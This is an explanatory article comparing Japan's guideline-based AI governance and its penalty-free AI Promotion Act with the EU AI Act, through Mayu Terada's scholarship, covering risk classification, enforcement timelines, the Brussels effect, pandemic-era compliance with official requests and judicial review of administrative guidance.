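# Mayu Terada on Japan's soft-law AI governance and the EU AI Act

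## Who is Mayu Terada, and which two systems does Terada compare?

Mayu Terada is a Japanese scholar of administrative and information law and a professor at Hitotsubashi University in Tokyo. For more than a decade, Terada has compared how Japan and the European Union regulate technology, starting with telecommunications, then moving to personal data and, since about 2018, artificial intelligence.

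The EU regulates AI through hard law, meaning binding rules backed by sanctions or other enforcement. Its AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, imposes duties that depend on the level of risk, and authorities can enforce them with large fines. Japan relies mainly on soft law: guidelines, principles and official requests that steer conduct without being legally binding. Since 2025 Japan has also had an AI statute, the AI Promotion Act, but it contains no penalties.

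### From telecommunications to AI

Terada studied law at Hitotsubashi and Keio universities, spent 2009–10 as a guest scholar in Kassel, Germany, and taught at International Christian University in Tokyo from 2012. According to the career record in Hitotsubashi University's *TERADA Mayu*, Terada became a professor at Hitotsubashi in September 2022 and moved to its Graduate School of Social Data Science in March 2024. The record also lists three stays at the Institute of Legal Informatics of Saarland University in Germany, in the summers of 2018 and 2019 and from September 2022 to March 2023.

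Terada's research grants follow a similar path. According to KAKEN's *寺田 麻佑*, Terada's entry in the Japanese database of publicly funded research, the early projects dealt with American and then EU telecommunications law, especially independent regulatory agencies. A project on AI and regulatory administration ran from 2022 to 2024. Terada also published books on EU and German telecommunications law (2017) and on advanced technology and public law (2020). The phrase "regulation and administrative organisation" appears, with small variations, in titles from 2016, 2018 and 2025. It reflects an administrative lawyer's interest in which public body should regulate a new technology and by what means.

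The database lists 312 outputs, although many appear several times, once for each grant. A large share are four-to-eight-page papers that Terada wrote with the lawyer Yoichiro Itakura for workshops of the Information Processing Society of Japan. The table lists the main items on AI regulation, with titles shortened and translated into English. In the table, a regulatory sandbox is a supervised trial of a new technology under temporarily adapted rules, and the Brussels effect is the spread of EU rules beyond the EU as foreign companies follow them or foreign governments copy them.

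| Year | Articles and papers | Talks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2018 | Advanced technology, regulatory methods and administrative organisation | A possible legal framework for AI research and development |
| 2019 | AI governance: fields that suit regulation and fields that do not; regulatory sandboxes | AI and the transformation of public law |
| 2021–22 | The EU's 2021 proposal for AI rules (with Itakura); the Council of Europe and democratic control of AI (with Itakura) | The EU's AI bill, regulatory sandboxes and lessons for Japan |
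| 2023 | EU rules for services that use large language models such as ChatGPT (with Itakura) | Law and generative AI in Japan |
| 2024 | AI use and digitalisation in Japan and the EU | Combining soft law and hard law in Japan; Japan's AI regulation compared with the EU's |
| 2025 | EU AI regulation, the Brussels effect and Japanese industry (with Itakura); the EU's draft code of practice for general-purpose AI (with Itakura) | Regulation and administrative organisation in the age of generative AI |

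KAKEN lists only the titles of the talks, which show what Terada was working on but not what Terada concluded. For Terada's 2026 talk on public administration and AI, in *Examining Safety and Security in the Digital Society from an ELSI Perspective*, the conference site shows only a title and keywords, and the rest requires a password. Terada has also continued to work on data law. In 2025, Terada and Itakura examined the EU's plan for a single European data space and its implications for Japan in *Legal Aspects and Challenges in the Strengthening of EU Data Sovereignty*.

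A much shorter text, *三部裕幸先生のご発表へのコメント* ("Comments on Hiroyuki Sanbe's presentation") (Terada, 2022), deals directly with soft and hard law. It is a sheet of bullet points that Terada, a month into the third Saarland stay, wrote in response to a presentation by the lawyer Hiroyuki Sanbe. Sanbe spoke on 26 October 2022 at Japan's communications ministry, to the AI subcommittee of a study group on information and communications law. At the time, the EU AI Act was still a bill and Japan had no AI statute. Terada comments on the bill's four levels of risk, who would assign systems to them, the law's reach outside the EU, and how soft law works in Japan. These comments address the bill, so they should not be read as a judgment of the law the EU adopted in 2024.

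### The EU AI Act

The final Act has 180 recitals, 113 articles and 13 annexes, according to its Japanese translator, 井奈波 (2025). Most of it resembles product-safety law in that a company must meet requirements before it puts a system on the market, and those requirements depend on what the system is for.

The EU AI Act bans a few practices outright, including social scoring. Most of its obligations apply to the next category down, high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it falls under Annex I or Annex III. Annex I covers AI that is itself a product under EU safety legislation, or a safety component of such a product. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including employment, education, law enforcement, migration and access to essential services. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks throughout the system's life, keep technical documentation and give the organisations that use the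 system enough information to use it properly.

Article 50 adds transparency duties for chatbots and AI-generated content, whether or not the system is high-risk. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, the large models on which other companies build products, with heavier duties for those that pose "systemic risk". The Act imposes few or no duties on many everyday uses of AI.

Enforcement is split between national market surveillance authorities, which supervise most systems, and the AI Office, a part of the European Commission, which oversees general-purpose models. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law of July 2026, widened the AI Office's remit. With some exceptions, the office now has sole charge of systems that run on a general-purpose model from the same company or corporate group, and of AI within the very largest online platforms and search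 engines. Its officials can inspect premises, demand access to systems and impose fines. Member states have moved more slowly. In the summer of 2026, the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reported that only a limited number had notified the Commission of their national contact points, and that several had not yet appointed any authorities.

The fines have three tiers. The maximum fine for a prohibited practice is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum is €15 million or 3% for breaching most other duties, including transparency duties, according to One Asia Lawyers' *日本の AI 法制* (2026), a law-firm survey of Japanese AI legislation that also covers foreign rules. It is €7.5 million or 1% for giving authorities wrong information. For smaller companies, the maximum is generally the lower of the two figures.

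Older accounts of the Act give August 2026 as the date of full application, and that is no longer right. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to delay the high-risk rules as part of a simplification package, the Digital Omnibus. Parliament and Council reached a deal in May 2026 and adopted the text in June. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the high-risk rules for Annex III would have started to apply. The recitals blame late technical standards and late preparation by national authorities. The delay is therefore law, with fixed dates:

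| Date | What applies |
| --- | --- |
| 2 February 2025 | Original prohibitions; duty to promote AI literacy among staff |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for new general-purpose models; penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | General application, including most transparency duties |
| 2 December 2026 | New ban on AI that produces child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images; marking of output from generative systems that were on the market before August 2026 |
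| 2 August 2027 | Rules for general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for Annex III uses |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for Annex I products |

The amendment also softened the literacy duty. Companies must now support their staff's understanding of AI rather than ensure a sufficient level of it. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the core obligations did not change, so companies have mostly gained time.

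### Japan's guidelines and the AI Promotion Act

Japanese policy starts from agile governance, in which the state sets goals, lets companies and others decide how to meet them, and continually revises the rules as the technology changes. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan’s AI Promotion Act*, the reasoning is that detailed advance rules in a fast-moving field soon go out of date and may hold back innovation. The government also has an economic motive, since private investment in AI in Japan has been low by international standards and it wants the country to be the easiest place in the world to develop and use the technology.

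The most practical document is the AI Guidelines for Business, which Japan's communications and economy ministries first issued in April 2024. It is non-binding guidance, with checklists, for companies that develop, provide or use AI. Version 1.2, issued on 31 March 2026, added an analysis of risks from AI agents and "physical AI", such as robots.

Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025, and it has been fully in force since 1 September 2025. Most of its 28 articles address the government. The Act creates an AI headquarters in the Cabinet, led by the prime minister and including every minister, and calls for a national Basic Plan. Only Article 7 sets out what businesses should do, which is to make active use of AI and cooperate with government measures.

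Neither duty carries a penalty, but sources differ on how strong the second one is. The Future of Privacy Forum describes it as a non-binding duty to make reasonable efforts. One Asia Lawyers point out that, under the article, companies shall "endeavour" to use AI but "must" cooperate. Their reading is probably safer, because the Forum's summary relies on a machine translation.

Under Article 16, the government is to analyse cases in which improper use of AI has infringed people's rights, and on that basis give companies guidance and advice and take "other necessary measures". According to press reports, officials have considered naming companies in some cases. A parliamentary committee asked the government not to impose excessive burdens or demand excessive disclosure. It also wanted risk-based regulation to remain an option if existing law can no longer deal with new dangers.

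Under Article 13 the government must also draw up guidelines in line with international norms. The AI headquarters adopted these on 19 December 2025. They do not define "appropriate" AI or set a minimum standard. They list ten considerations, fairness, safety and privacy among them, and ask each organisation to work out what these mean for its own products. Developers and business users should:

- run AI governance that involves senior management and covers the whole life of a system
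- explain, within reason, where training data and outputs come from
- guard against criminal misuse
- plan for breakdowns
- take account of the people and companies whose data they use.

The guidelines cover overseas companies that provide or use AI services in Japan.

The newest part of Japan's AI governance system is the second Basic Plan, which the Cabinet approved on 14 July 2026, less than seven months after the first. The government intends to revise the plan every year for the time being. Much of the second plan concerns AI agents and how they affect the way organisations work. In it, the government also promises to use the Article 16 powers more quickly and to review the whole system continuously, including the AI Promotion Act. This approach is called "responsible agile governance".

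### One product under both systems

Suppose a Tokyo company sells software that reads job applications, scores the applicants and ranks them. It has one customer in Munich and another in Osaka.

The lack of an EU office makes no difference to the Munich sale. The Act can apply to a foreign company when people in the EU use its system's output, and the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk AI are consistent with this. A non-EU company whose recruitment tool assesses candidates based in the EU may be directly subject to the rules, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker's *Draft Commission Guidelines on High-Risk AI*.

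The software is almost certainly high-risk. Annex III lists AI that filters job applications or evaluates candidates, because such systems can affect people's careers and livelihoods. There are exceptions, but according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026), a provider that relies on one must document its reasons, explain why the system does not profile people, and register the system in an EU database. A provider would struggle to explain why a tool that scores individuals does not profile them. On its help desk for the Act, the European Commission discusses a similar system, which ranks jobseekers for a public employment agency. The Commission classes that system as high-risk and rules out the exceptions, because the ranking directly affects which candidates reach employers.

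From 2 December 2027, the Tokyo company will need risk management, technical documentation and a conformity assessment, which is a check against the Act's requirements before sale. According to *EU AI Act and hiring systems*, Inzonex's guide for buyers of such software, the Munich employer will have to follow the instructions, keep logs, inform affected workers, make sure the input data suit the purpose, and appoint a competent person with real authority to override the system. A breach could cost up to €15 million or 3% of turnover.

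The new timetable leaves a gap for software already on the market before that date, because the high-risk duties apply to it only once its design changes significantly. The exception is software meant for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030.

In Osaka, nobody has to classify the software, register it or assess it before sale. But the December 2025 guidelines suggest that companies warn users against misuse that could lead to unfair discrimination, for example in employment decisions, according to Clifford Chance's *Still no fines, still no mandates* (2026). The law firm also finds that much of what the guidelines recommend is conceptually similar to the EU's duties for providers of high-risk systems. A company that had prepared to meet those duties in Munich would already have done much of what the Japanese government recommends in Osaka.

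If the company had prepared nothing and the software unfairly rejected women, the government could investigate and give advice under Article 16 of the AI Promotion Act, but the Act would not allow a fine. Clifford Chance says following the guidelines could also help directors in a dispute over whether they had done their duty. Ordinary law applies too. Japan's data protection statute covers the applicants' personal information, and in April 2026 the economy ministry published a guide to civil liability for harm involving AI. The guide separates AI that supports a human decision from AI that people rely on in place of their own judgement, so it could matter a good deal whether the Osaka recruiter ever looked at applicants below the top of the ranking.

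## What does Terada see as the strengths and gaps of the EU AI Act?

In the 2022 comment sheet, Terada does not praise the EU bill. Most of the points on the bill are a line or two long, and several are questions, some of which the final Act answers.

Terada credits the EU only in short papers with Itakura. In the abstract of *Draft AI Regulations 2021 in the EU*, Terada and Itakura (2021) expect the Commission's draft to become the world's first comprehensive legal rules on AI. In their paper on European data spaces, they describe the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, as a global standard and a model for other countries' laws. Neither statement is a judgment of how well the AI Act's risk-based rules work.

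The 2021 draft of the Act came before ChatGPT, and legislators added rules for general-purpose models later. Terada and Itakura (2024), in *Current Status and Challenges of Political Agreement*, note that Germany, France and other major member states objected to excessive regulation of generative AI, which made agreement harder. Parliament and Council still reached a provisional deal in December 2023.

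The 2023 paper on ChatGPT-type services and the 2025 paper on the Brussels effect are more directly relevant to the comparison. But only their titles are available, in KAKEN, and the titles don't show what Terada and Itakura concluded.

### Where the risk lines fall

Terada first argues that dividing AI systems into four risk levels creates risks of its own, and that where the lines fall could greatly affect Japanese industry. The sheet gives no example, but a company whose system falls just inside the high-risk category has a long list of duties, while a competitor just outside it may have almost none.

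One of those duties is to run a quality management system that covers, among other things, design, testing, data management, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. The trade lawyer Sekine, in *EU's AI Regulation and International Economic Law*, thinks this could be an onerous barrier to entering the EU market. In August 2021, a year before Terada made a similar complaint, Japan's business federation Keidanren told the Commission that the definitions of prohibited and high-risk AI were ambiguous and could discourage investment in Europe.

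The final Act is somewhat less strict than the draft. The Commission's draft required the data behind high-risk systems to be complete and free of errors, a standard few real datasets meet. According to Sekine, legislators added the words "to the best extent possible".

The Act also treats Japan's export industries differently from one another. AI in a medical device can be high-risk under the Act if the device needs an outside assessment before sale. Cars are on a separate list in Annex I, and most of the Act does not apply to them directly. AI requirements for cars will probably come through vehicle legislation instead.

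Furukawa, a lawyer at the Japanese AI company ABEJA, told a July 2025 webinar for Japanese companies that reviews of clients' AI systems had found few that were high-risk under the Act. Tokyo College (2025) wrote up the webinar in *ブリュッセル効果への対応* ("Responding to the Brussels effect"). This is one lawyer's experience, but it suggests that the burden is heavy for a few companies rather than for industry as a whole.

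Terada advised Japan to make its views known while the EU was still drafting the bill, using its observer seat on the Council of Europe's AI committee. The Council of Europe is separate from the EU, so this could influence the bill only indirectly, if at all.

### Who classifies a system?

Terada asks who would decide which level a system belongs to, and which national body would do it if the Commission left the job to member states. Terada also asks whether there would be a new AI review committee, or whether the Personal Information Protection Commission, Japan's data protection authority, could cover AI as well.

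The final Act splits the decision:

| Decision | Who makes it |
| --- | --- |
| Which uses are high-risk | Parliament and Council wrote the lists; the Commission can amend Annex III |
| Whether a particular system is high-risk | The provider first; a national authority, or in some cases the AI Office, can check and overrule the provider |
| Whether a general-purpose model poses systemic risk | The Act presumes it above 10²⁵ training calculations; the Commission can also designate models |
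| How large the fines for high-risk breaches are | Each member state, up to the EU maximum |

So the usual answer to Terada's question is the company itself, which assesses most high-risk systems before they go to market. In their 2021 abstract, Terada and Itakura write that the draft would require official approval in advance for facial recognition in AI-powered recruitment. Under the final Act, the provider of ordinary recruitment software assesses the product's conformity itself, and no authority has to approve it first. Some biometric systems need an outside assessor, but usually only where the provider has not fully applied recognised technical standards.

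Self-classification is quick, but it gives companies a reason to interpret the exceptions broadly. The main check on this is Article 80, which allows a national authority to re-examine a system that its provider has called low-risk, and to fine the provider if it misclassified the system to avoid the rules.

The Act creates no single review committee of the kind Terada imagined, but member states will generally have to put data protection authorities, or similarly independent bodies, in charge of supervising high-risk AI in policing, migration and the courts.

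### Do the rules differ between member states?

Terada said the EU is not a monolith, and thought it very possible that the substance of regulation would vary by country and that companies might have to prepare for each one separately.

This has proved too pessimistic about the main duties. The Act is a regulation, which applies directly in every member state, so a high-risk system must meet the same requirements in Munich and Madrid. The July 2026 amendment also moved some supervision from national authorities to the AI Office.

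But the Act leaves member states several choices. Each decides whether its police may use live facial recognition in public places, within the Act's limits, and to what extent it will fine its own public bodies. Member states may also keep or pass laws that protect workers better when employers use AI, so a company selling recruitment software still has to check national employment law.

Terada also warns about enforcement. In the summer of 2026, several member states had not yet appointed their authorities, so people might have had somewhere to send a complaint in one country but not in another. This difference in readiness may disappear. The rules for high-risk recruitment and education software start only in December 2027, so nobody can yet compare how strictly national authorities apply them, and Terada's warning cannot be properly tested until then.

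### How far does EU supervision reach?

Terada says that extraterritorial application, the use of EU law against companies outside the EU, poses a large risk. But in 2022 it was unclear how much supervision to expect, or whether it would extend beyond Big Tech.

Legally, the EU AI Act can apply to Japanese companies of any size. Kudo (2025), in *EU AI法とCoP、そして新たなガイドライン* ("The EU AI Act, the code of practice and the new guidelines"), explains the two main ways it does so. The Act covers any provider that puts a system on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. It also covers foreign providers and users of a system if its output is used in the EU.

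A company can also become the provider of a general-purpose model by modifying someone else's. Commission guidelines from July 2025 set the threshold at one third of the computing power used to train the original. If that figure is secret, the threshold is one third of 10²³ calculations, or of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk. Most ordinary fine-tuning uses far less. A company that becomes a provider this way has duties only for its modification, but if it is outside the EU, it may also need to appoint a representative there.

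Japanese companies disagree about how careful to be. At the Tokyo College webinar, Furukawa said that ABEJA takes no special steps to comply because its services are not aimed at the EU: they are in Japanese, customers must request an individual quotation, and the company has no European office. Furukawa admitted that there is no clear definition of AI "aimed at the EU" and borrowed these tests from practice under the GDPR. They are sensible, but the rule on output includes no test of language or offices. The telecommunications group NTT is more cautious and, as far as possible, blocks EU access to services it does not intend for that market.

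Terada also remarks that the EU's direction is partly political. Later events support this. In April 2025 the US government asked the EU to withdraw its draft code for general-purpose models, and in July, 45 European companies asked for a delay to the rules on those models. The Commission refused and the rules began on time. Four months later, the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules instead. *ARC Watching* (2026), a bulletin from the Japanese chemical company Asahi Kasei's research centre, attributes that proposal to consideration for the US government and large technology companies. The official reason was that standards were late and authorities were unprepared, and both explanations may be true.

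### The code of practice for general-purpose AI

The Act covers general-purpose models briefly and leaves much of the detail to a voluntary code of practice, so this part of the EU's hard law depends on soft law. In early 2025, Itakura and Terada studied the code in *Analysis and Implications of the EU Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The paper sets out to examine the draft of 19 December 2024 and draw lessons for Japanese legislation and practice. The abstract does not give the lessons.

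About 1,000 people helped draft the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, in four working groups on transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical safeguards, and governance. The second draft included duties to document a model and give the information to the AI Office and national authorities on request, as Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published second draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* records.

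The final version of 10 July 2025 differs from the one Itakura and Terada analysed. According to Tokyo College, the safety chapter shrank from about 60 pages to 40 and has fewer commitments. Whistleblower protection, previously a separate commitment, became an example of good practice. The Future Society, a non-profit, blamed lobbying by large American companies after the formal drafting had ended. The copyright chapter became stricter in places, where companies must now do what they previously had only to make "best efforts" to do.

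According to slides that Tokyo College (2025) published for an earlier session, a company that follows the code is presumed to comply with the Act. Jitsuzumi, an economist at Chuo University who took part in the drafting, disagreed at the July webinar, saying that signatories do not satisfy the Act automatically but have a ready-made way to show the authorities what they have done. Article 53 of the Act supports Jitsuzumi's view. It allows companies to rely on the code to demonstrate compliance, but the formal presumption comes only from following official European standards. A company that refuses to sign, as Meta did, has to find its own way to demonstrate compliance.

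Terada advised Japan to speak up, but Kudo counted only about three participants from Japan in the work on the code. One of them, Nemoto of NTT, said that the code reflected their comments on fine-tuning and smaller companies. However, the Commission ignored Nemoto's objections to how its separate guidelines measure computing power.

### Would two versions work?

Terada asks whether companies could make one version of a product that follows EU rules and another that does not. The sheet does not answer this question, which is also the central one in research on the Brussels effect.

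Anu Bradford, the legal scholar who coined the term, gives five conditions for the effect. The EU must have a large market, the capacity to enforce its rules, and the will to set strict ones. Companies must be unable to avoid the rules by relocating, as when a law applies based on where the customer is. Making separate products for different markets must also be impractical or too expensive. Otherwise, companies will follow EU rules only in Europe.

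Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, tentatively expected parts of the AI Act to spread through both companies' products and foreign laws. Greenleaf, in *EU AI Act*, also counts extraterritorial application as a Brussels effect. Extraterritorial application is best treated separately here, because a company must obey the Act where it applies and can choose only whether to follow it for customers the Act doesn't cover.

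A separate version for those customers saves money when building and maintaining it would cost less than applying the EU rules to them. Whether it does depends on which part of the product the rule affects.

Notices to users, labels on generated content and features that the EU bans are usually easy to switch on or off by country. Documentation and testing are different. Once a company has paid for them, using the results in Japan costs little, and customers there may value them. Companies made a similar calculation under the GDPR, when many multinationals found one standard cheaper than several, according to The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*

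Training data is the hardest part to separate. Furukawa gave the example of a company that collects copyrighted works in bulk, as Japanese law may allow, and trains a model for the Japanese market. If it later wants to sell that model in Europe, it may have to retrain it, because EU law lets rights holders opt out of such use. Furukawa advises companies that plan to sell in Europe to collect data to EU standards from the start. A company that never expects to sell there can keep the larger dataset and stay out of the European market, as ABEJA does.

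Separation also works only if the company can control where its product's output goes. Suppose the Tokyo company from the earlier example sells a lighter version of its recruitment software in Osaka, and a customer there uses it to rank applicants for a job in Munich. The output has reached the EU, so the Act may well apply. The company would need contract terms or technical controls to keep the output out of the EU. For this software, one model with one set of tests and documents, plus some extra notices for Munich, is probably cheaper than two products.

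A company that sells mainly in Japan and the United States has less reason to apply EU rules everywhere than it did when Terada wrote. The high-risk rules are late, several national authorities were not ready in 2026, and *Is there still a Brussels effect for artificial intelligence* (2025) describes how US policy has turned from safety to "America First". The company still has a reason to apply an EU rule everywhere if the rule affects how it trains a model, because a second training run can cost far more than a second set of notices.

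## Can guidelines without penalties be effective and legitimate?

In the 2022 comment sheet, Terada says that soft law in Japan has partly worked like hard law, and that Japan should make this better known. Terada's only evidence is a short remark that requests and self-restraint have been outstandingly effective. Terada does not name the pandemic, but by October 2022 the words *yōsei* (an official request) and *jishuku* (voluntary self-restraint) were widely known in Japan from the Covid-19 measures.

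Terada attributes the effect to legal culture, which outsiders may find hard to understand, and warns, without explaining how, that stricter regulation in Japan could go too far. Perhaps companies that already obey requests would respond to a rule with penalties by dropping even lawful projects. Terada adds that if Japan does legislate, it will have to explain to the EU that the thinking behind its law is completely different, for example on the use of AI and on how much facial recognition people accept.

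"Completely different" may be too strong. Ogawa (2024) interviewed businesses and surveyed citizens for *AI規制に対する日本の事業者と市民の考え方に関する調査から考える今後の展望* ("Prospects from a survey of Japanese businesses' and citizens' views on AI regulation"), and both groups broadly accepted that rules should become stricter as risk rises, as they do in the EU. Terada could still be right about overreaction, because people can support a principle and then apply it too cautiously.

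Two articles from 2024 might develop these claims, but Terada's KAKEN entry gives only their titles and publication details, not their arguments. One, in the *Hitotsubashi Business Review*, covers AI use and digitalisation in Japan and the EU. The other, which Terada wrote in German with Christian Geminn and Tomohiko Tatsumi, compares how public administration in Japan and Germany coped with the pandemic.

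Terada's project report for fiscal 2024, *トラスト可能な生成AIと法制度およびAIガバナンス体制の構築の研究* ("Research on trustworthy generative AI, legal systems and AI governance"), comes closest to a qualification. In the report's plans for the following year, Terada calls for researchers to share empirical findings on how soft-law methods work and take hold in practice. Terada also concludes from recent changes to South Korean law that governments need to respond quickly.

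### The pandemic requests

An administrative lawyer at Saitama University, Kurishima (2021), in *Öffentliches Recht und Corona* ("Public law and Covid"), explains what Japanese authorities could actually do in 2020. The main statute was a 2012 law on new strains of influenza, which parliament extended to Covid-19 in March 2020. It gave prefectural governors three instruments:

| Instrument | When governors could use it | Penalty for refusing in 2020 |
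| --- | --- | --- |
| General request for cooperation | With or without a state of emergency | None |
| Request to stay at home, or to close or restrict a large venue | Only in a state of emergency | None, though governors could publish a venue's name |
| Order to a venue that had refused a request without good reason | Only in a state of emergency | None, though governors could publish a venue's name |

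The closure of schools is strong evidence for Terada's claim. On 28 February 2020 the government asked every school to close from 2 March. It had no power to order this, because the law on school safety leaves closure to whoever runs the school. Even so, 99% of schools closed. Also on 28 February, the governor of Hokkaido declared an emergency and asked residents to stay at home, while admitting that no statute authorized this. Many people and businesses complied anyway.

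Governors rarely needed the third instrument, the order. During the national emergency of April and May 2020, they issued 12 orders, all to pachinko parlours (gambling arcades).

These figures don't show whether people were obeying the requests or acting out of fear of the virus. A restaurant with no customers has a reason to close whether or not a governor asks. Fear is a harder explanation for the school closures, since schools across the country closed within days of a single request. But local governments run most Japanese schools and work with the education ministry all the time, so they are not typical recipients of a request.

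Kurishima also explains the compliance less flatteringly than Terada does, attributing it to businesses' and individuals' fear of what others would say about them. The press reported on "self-restraint police", private citizens who damaged cars with number plates from other towns or pressed restaurant owners to close. On this account, the requests were backed by sanctions that neighbours applied. The government preferred requests because it believed, wrongly in Kurishima's view, that compulsory closures would oblige it to pay compensation.

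Less than a year after the first emergency, parliament decided that requests were not enough. Refusing a request still carried no penalty, but from 13 February 2021 a business that disobeyed an order during an emergency could be fined up to 300,000 yen, a little under $3,000 at the time. A new set of measures for use outside an emergency carried fines of up to 200,000 yen.

Tokyo soon used the new power. Between 26 February and 18 March it sent formal requests to 129 operators of restaurants, karaoke venues and similar businesses, asking them to close at 8 p.m. About one in five, 27 restaurants, refused without good reason. The city had selected these businesses, so the figure is weak evidence about Tokyo's restaurants in general. All but one of the 27 belonged to a single chain, Global Dining. All of the chain's restaurants shortened their hours when the orders came, although the company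 was preparing to sue.

So most people complied with requests, but one determined company complied only after binding orders. This fits Terada's wording, "in part", quite well. It also suggests that penalties matter most for the few who are willing to refuse in public.

### Would AI companies comply?

The social pressure that Kurishima describes can do little to influence how companies use AI unless someone discloses a problem, because outsiders cannot see how a company tested a hiring model or where its training data came from. During the pandemic, neighbours could see whether a restaurant was open at nine in the evening. The pandemic requests were also temporary and concrete, whereas the AI Guidelines for Business call for lasting changes to how a company works, and two companies may sincerely disagree about what "fairness" requires.

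Foreign companies pose a further difficulty, because a developer with no office, staff or long-standing ministry contacts in Japan has much less to lose there than a Tokyo restaurant chain.

Kyoko Yoshinaga, who works on technology law and policy at Keio University, gives the fullest defence of the Japanese model in *Japan's Hybrid Approach to AI Governance* (2025). Yoshinaga argues that Japanese companies tend to follow government guidelines because they expect that ignoring them would damage their reputation, lose them government support, or lead to stricter regulation. Leading companies often sit on the commissions that draft the guidelines, which commits them to the result. According to Yoshinaga, many technology companies were already following the three earlier sets of AI guidelines that the government merged into the 2024 version.

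Yoshinaga extends the argument to foreign companies, arguing that they could face operating restrictions or closer oversight if they ignore guidelines. This is the weakest part of the case because Yoshinaga gives no example, and the AI Promotion Act contains no power to restrict a company's operations, so any restriction would have to come from another law. Yoshinaga also gives no figures for how many Japanese or foreign companies comply.

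Financial incentives probably secure compliance more reliably than concern for reputation. The agriculture ministry's guidelines on contracts for AI and farm data are voluntary on paper. But according to the law firm Baker McKenzie, when farmers or cooperatives buy smart farming equipment with a government subsidy, the service contract for the system must comply with them. A supplier that ignores the guidelines therefore loses subsidised customers. Government purchasing can work in the same way. In May 2025 Japan's Digital Agency told ministries to apply the principles of the AI Guidelines for Business when they buy generative AI. An American supplier that wants those contracts has the same reason to comply as a Japanese one.

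Lawyers also add to the pressure. One Asia Lawyers warns companies that the lack of penalties does not mean they can do nothing.

Yoshinaga does not think soft law is enough by itself, and describes the Japanese model as a hybrid in which binding laws cover particular sectors. Firms that use high-speed trading algorithms, for example, must register and manage their risks under financial law. Yoshinaga concedes that the model depends on trust and voluntary compliance, and that the government may need stronger measures if these fail.

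### Who authorises guidance, and who can challenge it?

The legitimacy problem with soft law becomes more serious the better the guidelines work. If they work as well as Terada says, officials can in effect make rules that parliament never voted on, and a company that objects may have no formal decision to appeal against.

Terada does not raise this issue in the comment sheet, but Kurishima does when discussing the pandemic. Kurishima argues that the state only issued warnings and left the decisions to society, so it did not have to take responsibility for them. In Kurishima's view, a democratic state under the rule of law must set out in statute what people may and may not do.

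Yoshinaga argues that the AI Guidelines for Business are legitimate because the commission behind them included academics, lawyers, large technology companies, start-ups and civil-society organisations. This is only a partial answer, because consultation can show that a rule is sensible and that the people it affects had a say, but it does not make anyone answerable to voters. Consultation also helps participants most. A small company or a foreign developer without a seat on the commission has had less influence on the text, and still faces the same pressure to follow it.

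Japanese law has dealt with a version of this problem for decades. Ministries long steered industry through administrative guidance (*gyōsei shidō*), requests or advice that the recipient is legally free to refuse. Companies often felt unable to refuse, because the same ministry also issued their licences. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1993 set limits, and parliament has since added to them:

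| Article | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| 32 | Officials must stay within their agency's remit and rely on voluntary cooperation. They may not treat anyone worse for refusing. |
| 33 | Once an applicant for a permit has clearly refused guidance, officials may not obstruct the application by continuing to press. |
| 34 | Officials may not use a licensing power as a threat if they cannot or do not intend to use it. |
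| 35 | Officials must state the purpose and content of the guidance and who is responsible for it. They must normally put it in writing if the recipient asks. |
| 36-2 | A recipient whom officials have told to correct a breach of law can ask them to stop if the guidance does not meet the conditions in the statute behind it. |
| 39 | Agencies must publish drafts of certain general rules and normally take public comments for at least 30 days. |

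Article 32 is in tension with Yoshinaga's explanation of why companies comply. A company that follows advice because it fears losing government support fears something close to what the article forbids. Announcing a subsidy condition in advance is legally different from punishing a company afterwards for ignoring advice, but the two may feel much the same to the company.

The Act also has gaps that matter for AI. It defines administrative guidance as a request to specific persons, whereas the AI Guidelines for Business address companies in general. Article 32 therefore does not directly protect a company that departs from the guidelines, though it would apply if an official told that company to follow them. The Act requires public comment on standards that an agency will use to guide several recipients for the same purpose. It is less clear whether this duty covers a general handbook, so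 consultation on one may depend largely on the ministries' willingness. The Act's rules on guidance also do not bind local governments, which have their own ordinances, so those rules did not govern the requests governors made during the pandemic.

### When will courts review guidance?

Japanese courts usually will not annul guidance. They can annul an official act only if it is a "disposition", roughly a decision that directly determines someone's rights or duties. Guidance normally does not qualify because its recipient may refuse it.

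The Supreme Court has allowed review of non-binding recommendations when refusing to follow them has a serious consequence. In 2005 it considered a governor's recommendation that an applicant give up plans for a hospital. The applicant was free to ignore it, but doing so would almost certainly have excluded the hospital from the public health insurance system, on which nearly every Japanese hospital depends. The court treated the recommendation as a disposition and allowed the challenge.

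A company can also claim damages. In a 1985 case, officials in Tokyo had held back a building approval while they urged the developer to settle a dispute with neighbours. The Supreme Court held that they could not keep withholding approval once the developer had clearly and seriously refused to cooperate. In 1993 it found that the city of Musashino had acted unlawfully by pressing a developer to pay a "voluntary" contribution towards schools. The city's guidelines allowed it to withhold water from those who did not comply.

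In each of these cases, officials had tied a concrete loss to refusal. A company that follows AI guidelines only to protect its reputation would find it much harder to bring a case, because no official has taken anything from it.

The Global Dining case shows how much a formal order can help the company that receives it. While Tokyo only made requests, the chain had little to challenge in court. Once Tokyo issued an order, the chain could challenge it, and in May 2022 the Tokyo District Court held that the order had been unlawful. The court awarded no damages because it did not find the governor negligent. Hard law is harsher on a company that refuses to comply, but it also gives the company a better chance to show that the government was wrong.

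### Article 16 and "semi-hard law"

Article 16 of the AI Promotion Act gives some official AI advice a statutory basis, which partly answers the question about authority. The government is meant to base this advice on its own investigations. *Japan's Agile AI Governance in Action*, a report from the US think tank CSIS, suggests that for advanced models the government could draw on reports that developers already make under the G7's Hiroshima AI Process.

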